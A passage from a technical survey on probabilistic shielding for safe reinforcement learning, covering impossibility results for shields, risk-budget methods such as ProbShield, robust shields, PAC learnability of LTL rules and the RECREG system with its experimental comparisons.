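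The proof extends to any other threshold *p* by changing the first step. Let *x* be the smaller of *p*/2 and (1 − *p*)/2. The new first step sends the agent left with probability *x*, right with probability *x*, straight to the bad state with probability *p* − *x*, and otherwise to the good state. The total risk is exactly *p* if the agent takes the risky action on one side, and *p* + *x* if it does so on both. For a threshold of 0.01, these totals are 0.01 and 0.015.

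The threshold limits the sum of the risks on all branches, but the shield observes only the branch that the run follows. Whether the risky action on the left is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done on the right. With a threshold of zero, every branch must be free of violations, so a shield can check each one separately, which is why an exact strict shield can be both safe and fully permissive.

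The theorem applies to shields that have access only to the history and the agent's current choice. A component with access to the whole policy could compute the policy's violation probability in advance and intervene only if it was too high.

The same example shows how this limitation can reduce reward. Suppose the risky action on the left earns 10 and every other action earns 0. The best safe policy takes the risky action on the left whenever it can and earns 5 on average. A safe shield can permit this only if it always blocks the risky action on the right. If the reward is on the right instead, the agent earns nothing under the same shield.

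More generally, if a shield lets the agent take the risky action on the left with probability up to *c*, it must limit the probability on the right to 1 − *c*. Its over-blocking cost is then 5(1 − *c*) if the reward is on the left and at least 5*c* if the reward is on the right. At least one of these is positive, so no safe shield of this type has zero over-blocking cost for both reward functions.

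### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues define two shields that each give up one of the two properties. The optimistic shield assumes the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on every branch the run did not take, while the pessimistic shield assumes it would have behaved as dangerously as possible there.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken. Let ρ(s) be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state *s*. Let ρ(s, d) be the lowest probability if the agent draws its next action from the distribution *d* and then behaves as safely as possible. After the agent has visited states s₀ to sₜ and chosen distributions d₀ to dₜ, the incurred risk is

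Σ Pr(hₖ) · [ρ(sₖ, dₖ) − ρ(sₖ)], summed over k from 0 to t,

where Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the history up to step *k*, given the agent's choices. The shield allows the latest choice if the incurred risk is at most p − ρ(s₀), the difference between the threshold and the risk that nobody can avoid. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

In the example with two junctions, the unavoidable risk is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2, so the agent may incur an extra risk of 0.1. Suppose it tosses a coin at the first junction to decide between the shortcut and the detour. Then ρ(s₀, d₀) is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.045, which is less than 0.1, so the shield allows the coin toss.

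Now suppose the agent always proposes the shortcut at the second junction, which adds a risk of 0.09 whenever it gets there:

- If it took the first shortcut, the history has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The incurred risk rises by 0.45 × 0.09 to 0.0855.
- If it took the first detour, the history has probability 0.5. The incurred risk rises by 0.5 × 0.09 to 0.09.

Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield allows the second shortcut in either case. But the policy's true extra risk includes both branches, so it is 0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045 = 0.1305. The policy's probability of tipping over is therefore 0.2305, above the threshold.

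Heck and colleagues prove that an optimistic shield never changes a safe policy. But the shield's safety guarantee is weak, because it ensures only that the agent's choices on the current run could have come from some safe policy.

The pessimistic shield instead measures how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous policy. Let σ(s) be the highest probability of a violation from state *s*, and σ(s, d) the highest probability after choice *d* in that state. The incurred safety is the sum of Pr(hₖ) · [σ(sₖ) − σ(sₖ, dₖ)], and the shield allows a choice only if this sum is at least σ(s₀) − p. At the first junction, σ(s₀) is 0.271, so the agent needs an incurred safety of 0.071. The coin toss gives only 0.0405, so the shield blocks it. This shield makes every policy safe. It changes a choice only if the agent's behaviour so far could have come from an unsafe policy, but in practice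 this is nearly always the case.

In the five-state example, the optimistic shield allows the risky action on both sides, and the pessimistic shield blocks it on both. Suppose the risky action earns 10 on either side. The best safe policy then earns 5, while the best policy under the optimistic shield earns 10 and violates the rule every time. The optimistic shield's over-blocking cost is 5 − 10 = −5, which is negative because this shield does not enforce the threshold.

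### Saturated shields

Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. In the five-state example, each *c* between 0 and 1 gives a saturated shield that allows the risky action with probability up to *c* on the left and up to 1 − *c* on the right. None of these shields is more permissive than another, because each allows some policies that the others do not. Their rewards can still differ greatly, as in the calculation with the reward on one side.

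Heck and colleagues prove that every finite MDP has a saturated shield, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. They approximate such shields from logs of an agent's behaviour. The method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through the logged choices one at a time. It adds a choice if the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow is still safe, and discards it otherwise. The order matters, because allowing a useless risk early may use up the violation probability needed for a valuable one later.

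This offline shield needs a log before the agent starts. An online version starts without data and updates itself after each episode, so it blocks a new risky choice at first but may allow it in later episodes. Updating after every step would be faster but unsafe. In the five-state example, a shield that updated immediately would allow the risky action on the left in runs that went left and on the right in runs that went right, so the combined risk would again be 1.

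### How many actions the shields allow

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four models. One is a corridor of 5 by 3 cells with slippery floors and a pit. Another is a power manager that must serve requests before its battery runs out. The other two are drone deliveries on grids of 13 by 8 and 21 by 15 cells, where the drone may crash into other drones. On each model they tested three agents at three thresholds. The greedy agent maximises reward without regard to safety, the timid agent prefers safe choices, and the random agent chooses uniformly among the available actions.

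In the corridor with the greedy agent and a threshold of 0.1, the classical strict shield allowed only 2% of the agent's actions, while the offline shield allowed about 20%. The results for the greedy agent at a threshold of 0.2 show how much the models differ. The figures in brackets are probabilities of violation:

| Model | No shield | Classical shield | Additive delta-shield | Offline shield |
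| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 100% (0.125) | 2% (0) | 74% (0.125) | 97% (0.125) |
| Power manager | 100% (0.479) | 77% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 91% (0.097) |
| Small drone grid | 100% (0.240) | 21% (0) | 100% (0.240) | 66% (0.200) |
| Large drone grid | 100% (0.912) | 16% (0) | 92% (0.139) | 74% (0.200) |

The additive delta-shield often behaved either like the classical shield or like no shield at all. It exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations of model, agent and threshold. In the corridor, the greedy agent was already safe at a threshold of 0.2, yet the delta-shield blocked about a quarter of its actions. On the large drone grid, however, the delta-shield happened to stay within the threshold and was more permissive than the offline shield.

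The pessimistic shield was safe but allowed barely more than the classical shield. The optimistic shield allowed nearly every action in many cases. On the large drone grid, the greedy agent still crashed in 59% of simulated runs with this shield at a threshold of 0.2. Such figures may be too low because the simulations lasted only 50 steps. For the power manager, the optimistic shield allowed practically all of the greedy agent's actions, and the simulated violation rate was about 0.165, but the exact violation probability for the unshielded agent is 0.479.

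Memory often made a large difference. A memoryless version of the offline shield allowed only 2% of the greedy agent's actions in the corridor at a threshold of 0.1, the same as the classical shield. But memoryless shields can learn faster from limited data, because a choice that is acceptable after one history is acceptable after all of them. On the small drone grid with the random agent at a threshold of 0.2, the memoryless shield allowed 81% of actions and the offline shield only 72%, probably because a random agent seldom repeats a long history exactly.

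These percentages measure permissiveness, so the experiments show that accounting for past risk makes shields less restrictive, but they don't show how much reward this recovers.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

The shield over-blocks in the five-state example because it has to divide the accepted risk between left and right without information about the reward. ProbShield (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*) lets the learning agent decide how to divide the risk.

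ProbShield adds a number *b* between 0 and 1 to the state. This risk budget is the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur, and it starts at the threshold *p*. At each step the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, together with a new budget b(s′) for every possible next state *s′*. The shield enforces two conditions:

- The expected value of the next budget must not exceed the current budget.
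- No budget b(s′) may be lower than ρ(s′), the lowest risk achievable from *s′*.

With both shortcuts available and a threshold of 0.2, the robot starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut, it tips over with probability 0.1, and the budget for that outcome must be 1. This leaves a budget of at most (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.111, at the second junction. The second shortcut requires a budget of 0.19, so the robot may take it at most about 12% of the time. If the robot takes the first detour, it can keep its whole budget of 0.2 and take the second shortcut every time.

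The two conditions guarantee that the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most the starting budget *p*. A bad state always has a budget of 1, and no budget is negative, so the probability that the run has reached a bad state by step *n* is at most the expected budget at that step. The first condition prevents the expected budget from rising above *p*. Since this holds for every *n*, the bound applies to the whole run.

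The shield also excludes no safe policy. For any safe policy, the budget after each history can be set to the probability that the policy will break the rule from then on. The average of the next budgets then equals the current one, and no budget is below the lowest achievable risk, so both conditions hold. For every reward function, the best policy under the shield therefore achieves as much reward as the best safe policy, so no reward is lost to over-blocking.

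This does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues, because the agent gives ProbShield budgets as well as actions. In the five-state example, the agent must set the budgets for both sides before chance sends it left or right. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. If the reward is on the left, a learner can discover that the first division is best. A trained policy that proposes only actions would need another component to choose the budgets.

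In practice, engineers have to approximate ρ. Standard value iteration approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early would underestimate the risk. ProbShield instead computes an upper bound. The reward then falls slightly short of the optimum but approaches it as the bound tightens, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold.

This makes learning harder because the state now includes a continuous number, and with each action the learner must also choose a risk budget for every state the action might lead to. In tests on several grid worlds, a streaming task and *Pac-Man*, the shielded learner stayed within the threshold during training but usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one. It was much slower in two grids where the direct route led through lava and the safe route was hard to find. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid the extra choices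 by fixing a risk allowance for each step in advance, with the allowances adding up to at most the threshold.

### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

ProbShield needs the probabilities that matter for safety, and engineers usually have to estimate them from data. Suppose an action has a true risk of 0.01 and was tried 50 times in the data. There is about a 60% chance that none of those attempts ended badly, in which case the simplest estimate of the risk is zero. A shield relying on this estimate would treat the action as perfectly safe.

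In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended risk budgets to robust MDPs, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value. They compute these ranges with the standard Clopper–Pearson method. For 50 attempts without an accident, a 95% interval runs from 0 to about 7%. For 5,000 attempts with 50 accidents, it runs from about 0.7% to 1.3%. The actual intervals must be wider, because the chosen confidence level applies to all of them being correct at once.

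The robust shield requires that the expected next budget not exceed the current budget, even if an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the ranges. It runs the automaton for the rule alongside the environment, so it can enforce any safety rule written in LTL. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy that respects the budgets obeys the rule with probability at least 1 − p in the real environment. This guarantee has a confidence of 95% when the ranges contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence.

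A fixed dataset does not provide this guarantee by itself. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) also computes worst-case risks from intervals, but its shield compares each action's risk with a fixed limit and ignores the risk already taken. Even if all the intervals are correct, the risks of the permitted actions can add up to more than the limit.

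Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also bound the over-blocking cost of the robust shield. Suppose the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B. The best policy under the shield then earns at most 2B(ε + ηH/(κ + ηH)) less than the best safe policy, where:

- ε measures the error from computing the worst-case risks only approximately;
- η is the largest difference between the true transition probabilities and any probabilities within the ranges;
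- H is an upper bound on the expected number of steps until the run either breaks the rule or becomes permanently safe;
- κ is the margin by which some policy can stay below the threshold even in the worst case.

The result assumes that the model includes every random event that could affect which policies are safe, and that the possible transitions can be determined from the data. As more data narrow the ranges, η approaches zero, leaving only the computational error. The loss is largest when the safest policy barely meets the threshold, because κ is then small and even a little uncertainty can rule out most risky choices.

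For realistic amounts of data, the bound can be too loose to be useful. If B = 10, H = 100, κ = 0.04 and η = 0.001, and ε is ignored, the bound is about 14, while no two policies can differ by more than 20. Reducing it to about 0.5 would require η = 0.00001 and therefore about 10,000 times as much data, because statistical errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size. The general formula for H is even more conservative, giving 10¹¹ steps for ten states in the product and a smallest relevant probability of 0.1.

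In experiments, the robust shields did much better than these bounds suggest. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested them on two versions each of a streaming task, a grid world with bombs and *Pac-Man*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. Where a robust shield existed, it kept the measured violation rate within the threshold. Its reward was low with few samples, but came close to that of a shield with the true probabilities as the number of samples grew.

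Shields based on simple estimates often earned high rewards with few samples, but they frequently exceeded the allowed violation probability. The reward they lost to over-blocking may therefore have been negative. The measured violation rates are rough because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, which is too few to distinguish a violation probability of 1% from one of 3%. The samples also came from a simulator, where the researchers could try every action in every state without causing harm.

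## Learning and exploring when the dynamics are unknown

A robot that learns in a real building, unlike one trained in a simulator, can cause harm as it tries actions to gather data. To shield it, engineers need to know which actions are dangerous, but the robot may only be able to find out by trying them. Brorholt and colleagues point out that cautious exploration reduces violations during training but can also keep a learner from finding routes that are faster, safer or both.

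Suppose a robot can drive over a ramp or around it, and nobody knows how slippery the ramp is. A shield that blocks the ramp until there is evidence that it is safe also prevents the robot from collecting that evidence. If the shield instead allows the ramp until there is evidence of danger, the robot may have to fall before the shield blocks it.

### Why observations alone are not enough

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines which temporal-logic rules an agent can learn to satisfy if it starts without knowing the transition probabilities. The paper uses the standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires the agent to find a near-optimal policy with high probability, within a number of steps that depends only on the size of the environment and the chosen accuracy and confidence.

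Their counterexample amounts to a room with two levers, one of which the robot must pull at each step. One lever opens a door to a charger with probability *q*, the other opens a trapdoor with probability *q*, and otherwise nothing happens. The rule is never to fall through the trapdoor, but the robot does not know which lever is which. Always pulling the charger lever obeys the rule with probability one, while always pulling the trapdoor lever eventually breaks it with probability one.

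If each pull has an effect with probability *q*, the probability of at least one effect in N pulls is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. When *q* is one in a billion, this is 0.1% after a million pulls, and until something happens the robot can only guess. Whatever N the designers choose, it will be too small if *q* is low enough.

Yang and colleagues prove that a rule is PAC-learnable exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run obeys it. This excludes every liveness rule and "never fall through the trapdoor". Discounted reward avoids the problem because an event that takes a billion steps on average has almost no effect on the discounted total. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) had already noted that no finite number of trials can distinguish a probability of 1 from one slightly below 1. It therefore combines temporal logic with features of reward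 functions, which changes what the rules mean.

### What prior knowledge makes possible

The alternative is to keep the rule and assume something about the environment. For a strict safety rule, knowing the transition graph is enough, because an exact shield depends only on which transitions are possible. The agent can then explore safely from the first step and needs data only to maximise reward. With a positive violation threshold, the probabilities matter too, but knowing the graph still reduces the data needed. For example, an action with only one possible outcome needs no trials.

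Without the graph, no number of trials can exclude an outcome that has never occurred. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore also consider the case where engineers know a lower bound on every positive transition probability. Suppose this bound is 0.01 in an environment with 100 states and four actions, and the learned model must be correct with 95% confidence. If an action has always had the same outcome, their method needs about 1,400 trials to exclude any other. In their experiments, they could not build the shield that had to learn the graph with fewer than a certain number of samples.

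Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, showed that all omega-regular rules are learnable with one additional number, the recurrence time T. Under any memoryless deterministic policy, a run of T steps has probability at least 1 − ε of visiting every state of some inescapable group at least twice, which reveals the run's long-term behaviour. In the room with two levers, T grows as *q* shrinks.

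The algorithm treats every action with too few trials as if it were certain to succeed. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model, runs it for T steps and updates the model. It repeats this until the policy no longer leads to untested actions within T steps. The amount of data required is polynomial in T and the other parameters.

If engineers know only the smallest positive transition probability η, the recurrence time in an environment with |S| states is at most

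2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − η^|S|).

For ten states, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 7 × 10¹¹ steps. The true recurrence time may be much shorter, so a minimum probability may give little information about long-term behaviour.

The algorithm also does not make exploration safe, because its optimism sends the agent towards untested actions, including dangerous ones. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin could enforce a parity rule during learning because their agent was given the graph.

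A safe backup policy is another kind of prior knowledge. If engineers know that the backup can take over after an action and keep the risk low, the agent can try that action. This is difficult to establish for an action whose effects are unknown.

### RECREG's two policies

Goodall and Belardinelli built their system RECREG around a backup policy that the agent can learn alongside its task policy. The task policy maximises reward, while the backup policy minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. Both take the state of the product MDP as input, which includes the current state of the rule's automaton.

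The backup policy learns from a penalty of 1 for each step in a violating state. Ordinary discounting would shrink the penalty for later violations, so RECREG applies the discount only after a violation. Every violation then has the same total penalty, 1/(1 − γ), so minimising the expected penalty is the same as minimising the probability of violation.

At step *t*, the shield calculates the risk of a violation if the agent takes the task policy's proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If this risk is below a limit *pₜ*, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses. The limits add up to at most the violation threshold *p*. For an episode of *T* steps, each limit can be *p*/*T*. For endless runs, one choice is *pₜ* = 6*p*/(π²(*t* + 1)²). With *p* = 0.05, the limit is about 0.03 for the first step and 0.0003 for the tenth.

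Goodall and Belardinelli's first theorem states that the total risk then stays within *p* if the backup policy's risk from the start is below *p*. Their proof leaves out the risk the backup policy takes before the task policy first acts. Suppose *p* is 0.1 and the limit at each of two steps is 0.05. At the first step, every action breaks the rule with probability 0.09, so the backup policy has to act. At the second step, the backup policy could avoid all further risk, but the shield lets the task policy take an action with a risk of 0.04. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04 = 0.126, which exceeds *p*.

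The guarantee holds if the step limits and the backup policy's initial risk add up to at most *p*. The backup policy's remaining risk stays the same on average while it acts, and each permitted task action raises that risk by at most pₜ. The original theorem is therefore correct when the backup policy's initial risk is zero.

The task policy also has to learn which actions the shield will block. RECREG's safety-aware update sets the value of every blocked action to zero and updates permitted actions as usual. If all rewards are zero or more, a blocked action never has a higher value than a permitted one, and the estimates converge to the best values available under the step limits. This result doesn't cover one of the test environments, where rewards are 0 and −1. Unless the designers shift those rewards upwards, a blocked action there has a value at least as high as any permitted one.

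### Exact, model-based and model-free shielding

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield obtains the risks:

| Mode | Source of the risk estimates | When the safety guarantee applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | From the first step |
| Model-based | Transition probabilities estimated from past steps | After enough visits to every state-action pair |
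| Model-free | A table of risks learned directly from experience | In the limit of training |

The safety theorem for model-based mode and the convergence theorem for all three modes also assume that if an action's eventual risk reaches the limit, its risk over the next H steps does too, where H is fixed. This is reasonable for a car that can no longer brake in time, but not for a slow leak that takes more than H steps to cause harm.

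In model-based mode, the shield allows an action only if its estimated risk is below the limit by at least a margin *e*, which covers errors in the estimate. Small errors in the transition probabilities can add up over H steps, so each estimated distribution has to be accurate to within e/H. To achieve this with probability 1 − δ, the agent must visit every state-action pair a number of times of the order of

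(H/e)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With H = 10, e = 0.01, |S| = 100, |A| = 4 and δ = 0.05, this is 10⁶ × 100 × 9, or about 9 × 10⁸ visits per pair, up to a constant factor. All 400 pairs together would need about 3.6 × 10¹¹ visits. At 1,000 steps per second, that would take more than 11 years.

The factor |S| reflects the number of possible outcomes of each action. If a known graph shows that no action has more than four, 4 can replace 100 in the formula, which reduces the figure to about 3.6 × 10⁷ visits per pair. The formula does not depend on the size of the rule's automaton, because the automaton's transitions are already known.

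But the theorem does not show how to make these visits safely. They include the dangerous pairs, and the guarantee applies only after the visits are complete. Even then, Goodall and Belardinelli allow a failure probability of 2δ at every step. With δ = 0.05, these probabilities add up to 1 after ten steps, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance of failure. A tighter analysis could count errors in a finished model once instead of at every step.

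The shield can either calculate the risks exactly from the estimated model or simulate many runs and count the violations. For the settings in the experiments, the theory requires about 80 million simulated runs per check, but the researchers used about 8,000. The experiments therefore show how the method performs in practice but do not test its formal guarantee.

Model-free mode learns the risk of each action in each state over the next H steps under the backup policy, without using a model. The estimates converge if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A shield makes this condition harder to meet, because if it wrongly blocks an action, the estimate for that action can improve only when the backup policy happens to try it. In the convergence proof, the backup policy's cost estimates start at zero, so the policy initially treats every action as harmless.

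### Optimal under step limits or under the threshold

RECREG's convergence theorem concerns the best policy under the step limits, which may earn less than the best policy under the overall threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 for an episode of 100 steps. At the first step, the robot can choose a shortcut with a risk of 0.04 and a reward of 10, or a risk-free detour with a reward of 6. The threshold permits the shortcut, but a uniform step limit of 0.0005 blocks it, as does the decreasing series, whose first limit is 0.03. Over-blocking therefore reduces the reward by 4 in both cases, however long the robot trains.

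Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that uniform limits are usually too cautious. They suggest starting with the whole threshold as a budget and subtracting only the immediate risk of each action. This would allow the shortcut, but the total risk can exceed the threshold because the same budget carries over to every outcome of an action.

For example, suppose the budget is 0.3 and an action leads to a safe room or a dangerous room with equal probability. In the dangerous room, a violation follows with probability 0.5 whatever the robot does. The action has a total risk of 0.25 but no immediate risk, so the robot still has its full budget in the safe room and can take a further risk of 0.29 there. The total risk is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.395, which exceeds the budget. ProbShield avoids this error by giving each outcome its own budget.

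### Comparisons with penalties and with ProbShield

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with several other methods on small environments. The simplest alternative was Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations. Others used a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training. The table gives the average return over the last 100 training episodes and ten random seeds, with the measured probability of obeying the rule in brackets:

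| Method | Streaming | Bridge crossing | Colour Bomb, third rule | Mini Pac-Man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required probability | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| RECREG, exact | −21.4 (0.951) | 1.000 (1.000) | 26.3 (0.997) | 0.995 (0.997) |
| ProbShield | −26.0 (0.990) | 0.933 (0.978) | 19.0 (0.985) | 0.966 (0.993) |
| RECREG, model-based | −22.9 (0.985) | 0.997 (0.998) | 23.2 (0.996) | 0.063 (0.984) |
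| RECREG, model-free | −21.7 (0.961) | 0.998 (0.998) | 26.5 (0.979) | 0.912 (0.894) |
| Q-learning, fixed penalty | −22.3 (0.975) | 0.998 (0.998) | 22.4 (0.947) | 0.925 (0.883) |
| PPO, Lagrangian | −25.0 (0.990) | 0.000 (0.959) | 19.1 (0.968) | 0.978 (0.891) |
| Q-learning, no safety method | 0.0 (0.000) | 0.303 (0.368) | 32.7 (0.000) | 0.989 (0.396) |

In the streaming task, the agent must keep a data buffer from emptying but is penalized each time it uses the fast download rate. The third Colour Bomb rule, whose automaton has 22 states, requires an agent that touches a bomb to reach a medical station within ten steps and stay there briefly.

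Mini Pac-Man, which has 8,124 states, is the clearest example of how performance can suffer when the probabilities are unknown. With known probabilities, RECREG collected almost all the reward and stayed within the threshold. With an estimated model, it slightly exceeded the threshold and earned almost no reward. The model-free version earned a reward of 0.912 but broke the rule in about 11% of episodes, when only 1% was allowed.

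RECREG did not always beat the simpler methods. On a smaller Colour Bomb grid where the agent only had to avoid bombs, it earned 1.000 with the fixed penalty and 0.911 with the model-free shield, and was safe enough with both. The shield had a clearer advantage on the larger grid, where the fixed penalty led to more violations under all three rules tested. The required probability for that grid is uncertain because the results table gives 0.99 and the description of the environment gives 0.975. The model-free version reached probabilities between 0.978 and 0.980, which meet only the lower requirement.

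Penalty methods can also be sensitive to changes in the reward. In a further test, Goodall and Belardinelli added intermediate rewards that should leave the best policy unchanged. With one scheme, the penalty learner settled on a completely safe policy that earned no reward, while RECREG still learned a useful but suboptimal policy. Another scheme helped both methods. Both also learned much faster when they used each observed transition to update their estimates for every state of the rule's automaton.

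Exact RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in all four environments. But ProbShield excludes no safe policy, so its best possible reward is at least as high as that of any other shield that enforces the same threshold. Its lower reward must therefore come mainly from the learned policy falling short of the best one the shield allows. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this shortfall to ProbShield's large action space.

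The set-up also matters, since RECREG used tables while ProbShield used neural networks trained with PPO. The listed settings give ProbShield a risk budget of 0.01, although the streaming task permits 0.04 and the bridge 0.05. ProbShield's measured safety of 0.990 on the streaming task matches this stricter budget, and the budget probably explains part of its lower reward there. RECREG fell slightly short of the required probability on that task, though within the margin of error.

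### Shielding with a learned simulator

Tables of states are impractical for tasks with camera images. Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, a learning system that trains a neural network to predict future observations and rewards. Before each action, the shield uses this network to simulate 512 possible futures, each 30 or 50 steps long. If the estimated risk exceeds 0.01, the backup policy takes over.

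They tested this version on *Seaquest* with two rules. The first requires the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never to run out of oxygen and to avoid being hit. The second gives it 30 steps to reach the surface after picking up a diver. The violation rates are in units of 10⁻⁴:

| Method | First rule: return | First rule: violations | Second rule: return | Second rule: violations |
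| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 alone | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3, Lagrangian | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| Earlier model-based shield | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

RECREG had the highest average return under both rules, but with only five random seeds, its lead under the second rule is within the margin of error. The first rule largely describes good play, so the shield may have helped the learner find a better strategy. The Lagrangian version greatly reduced violations of the second rule but lost about three quarters of the return.

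RECREG's safety theorem does not cover these runs. An episode can last 27,000 steps, so limits of 0.01 per step could add up to 270, far above any meaningful threshold. The simulated futures are also only as reliable as the network that generates them.

Safer behavior earned less reward in Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks in which the shortest way to a goal often leads through hazards. Compared with unshielded DreamerV3, RECREG reduced the return by 22%, 62% and 57% on three tasks, and reduced violation rates by factors of about 11, 9 and 23. The Lagrangian version earned a higher return than RECREG on each task but committed more violations.

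### The data cost of a strict limit

RECREG's visit bound applies to one algorithm, while research on constrained MDPs addresses how much data any learner needs when expected cost is limited.

If small violations of the cost limit are acceptable, learning with the limit takes data of the same order as learning without it. For episodes of H steps in an environment with S states and A actions, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that about SAH³/ε² observed steps are enough to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and whose cost exceeds the limit by at most ε.

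If the learned policy must not exceed the limit at all, the bound rises to about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where the Slater constant ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay within the limit. The bound grows by a factor of H²/ζ², which is 10,000 for H = 100 and ζ = 1.

This factor arises because the learner's cost estimates contain errors, so it has to aim for a stricter limit than the real one. To gain a safety margin Δ, it can follow the most cautious policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes. Each of these episodes may lose up to H in reward, so keeping the average loss per episode within ε requires Δ to be at most εζ/H. The cost estimates then have to be accurate to within εζ/H instead of ε, and the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

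*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), by Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, proves matching upper and lower bounds for discounted rewards, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H, so the additional data is unavoidable in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same dependence on 1/(ε²ζ²) for average reward. When there are several limits, as in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), ζ is the largest margin that a single policy can keep on all of them at once, so adding a limit can never increase ζ.

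A violation threshold is a special case in which the expected cost is the probability of breaking the rule. No policy can be more than *p* below a threshold of *p*, so ζ is at most *p*. With *p* = 0.01 and H = 100, the factor H²/ζ² is at least 10⁸, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. For violation thresholds, this is only an upper bound on the data needed, because the matching lower bound concerns the hardest constrained MDPs, which may have a different kind of cost. The results apply to the policy the learner finally returns, so they do not guarantee safety while it collects data.

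### Shields that improve during training

Adaptive shields update their model as the agent learns. Brorholt and colleagues assume the graph is known and estimate the probabilities from the agent's experience. Every 1,000 episodes, they compute a new shield that looks 100 steps ahead and has a risk limit of 5%. Their default shield assumes the worst probabilities within the estimated ranges.

This shield guarantees very little at the start of training. With little data, almost every action looks unsafe, and a shield that blocked everything would leave the agent with no move. It therefore falls back on allowing every action whose estimated risk is within 0.01 of the lowest, which means it blocks nothing when all actions look equally risky.

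Later the shield may restrict exploration too much, because it does not distinguish actions known to be risky from actions the agent has hardly tried. To prevent this, the agent ignores the shield in 5% of steps and chooses at random from all actions. Without these steps, it missed better routes in two of the five test environments. However, they also mean that any training step could be unshielded.

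In one environment, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well and had to avoid falling in. An unshielded agent earned a reward of 30.4, but its final policy broke the rule in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.9 with a violation rate of 4.5%. With the adaptive shield, which had to learn the probabilities, the violation rate was similar, at 3.9%, but the reward was only 8.3. Most of the difference in reward between the two shields comes from having to learn the probabilities, which made either the adaptive shield block more actions or the agent explore less.

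The effect of updating the shield more often depended on the environment. Near the gravity well, reward fell to −2.3 with updates every 250 episodes, while updates every 2,000 episodes raised it to 12.9 but increased the violation rate to 8.2%. In another environment, frequent updates gave the highest reward. The length of the lookahead also affected the agent's choices. One environment offered a safe road and a more profitable road whose risk built up over 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent chose the profitable road and broke the rule in 40.1% of episodes. With 100 steps, it chose the safe road, and its reward fell from 9.6 to 5.1.

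Cautious estimates can make the final policy less safe. In an aircraft task, the agent found an acceptable route early and gathered most of its data there. This data narrowed the estimated ranges for that route and made it look safer than less familiar ones, so the shield kept the agent on it even though better routes may have existed. Optimistic estimates led to more exploration and a safer policy.

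Some methods do not need the graph. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) learns an automaton from the system's observed behaviour and builds a shield from it. In experiments, this reduced unwanted exploration and often improved the final controller. The method assumes that the system is deterministic once the actions of the controller and the environment are fixed. Without prior knowledge, such a shield cannot reliably block a new kind of danger until the agent has experienced something similar.

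*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) starts with a previously collected dataset and infers the hidden properties of the current environment while the agent acts. The shield filters out actions according to the uncertainty of its predictions. Its theoretical guarantee limits the average rate of safety costs, and the limit depends on prediction accuracy. This is weaker than a limit on the probability of ever breaking a rule, because even a low rate can produce a violation during a long enough run.

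## Simulation experiments with and without a shield

A shield limits what a learner can try, but it can also keep the learner from spending training time on failures. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have trained the same learner with and without a shield and compared how quickly the reward rises. The reward usually rose faster with the shield. But in most of these experiments, violations carried a large penalty or ended the episode, so obeying the rule also helped the learner earn reward.

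### The first experiments

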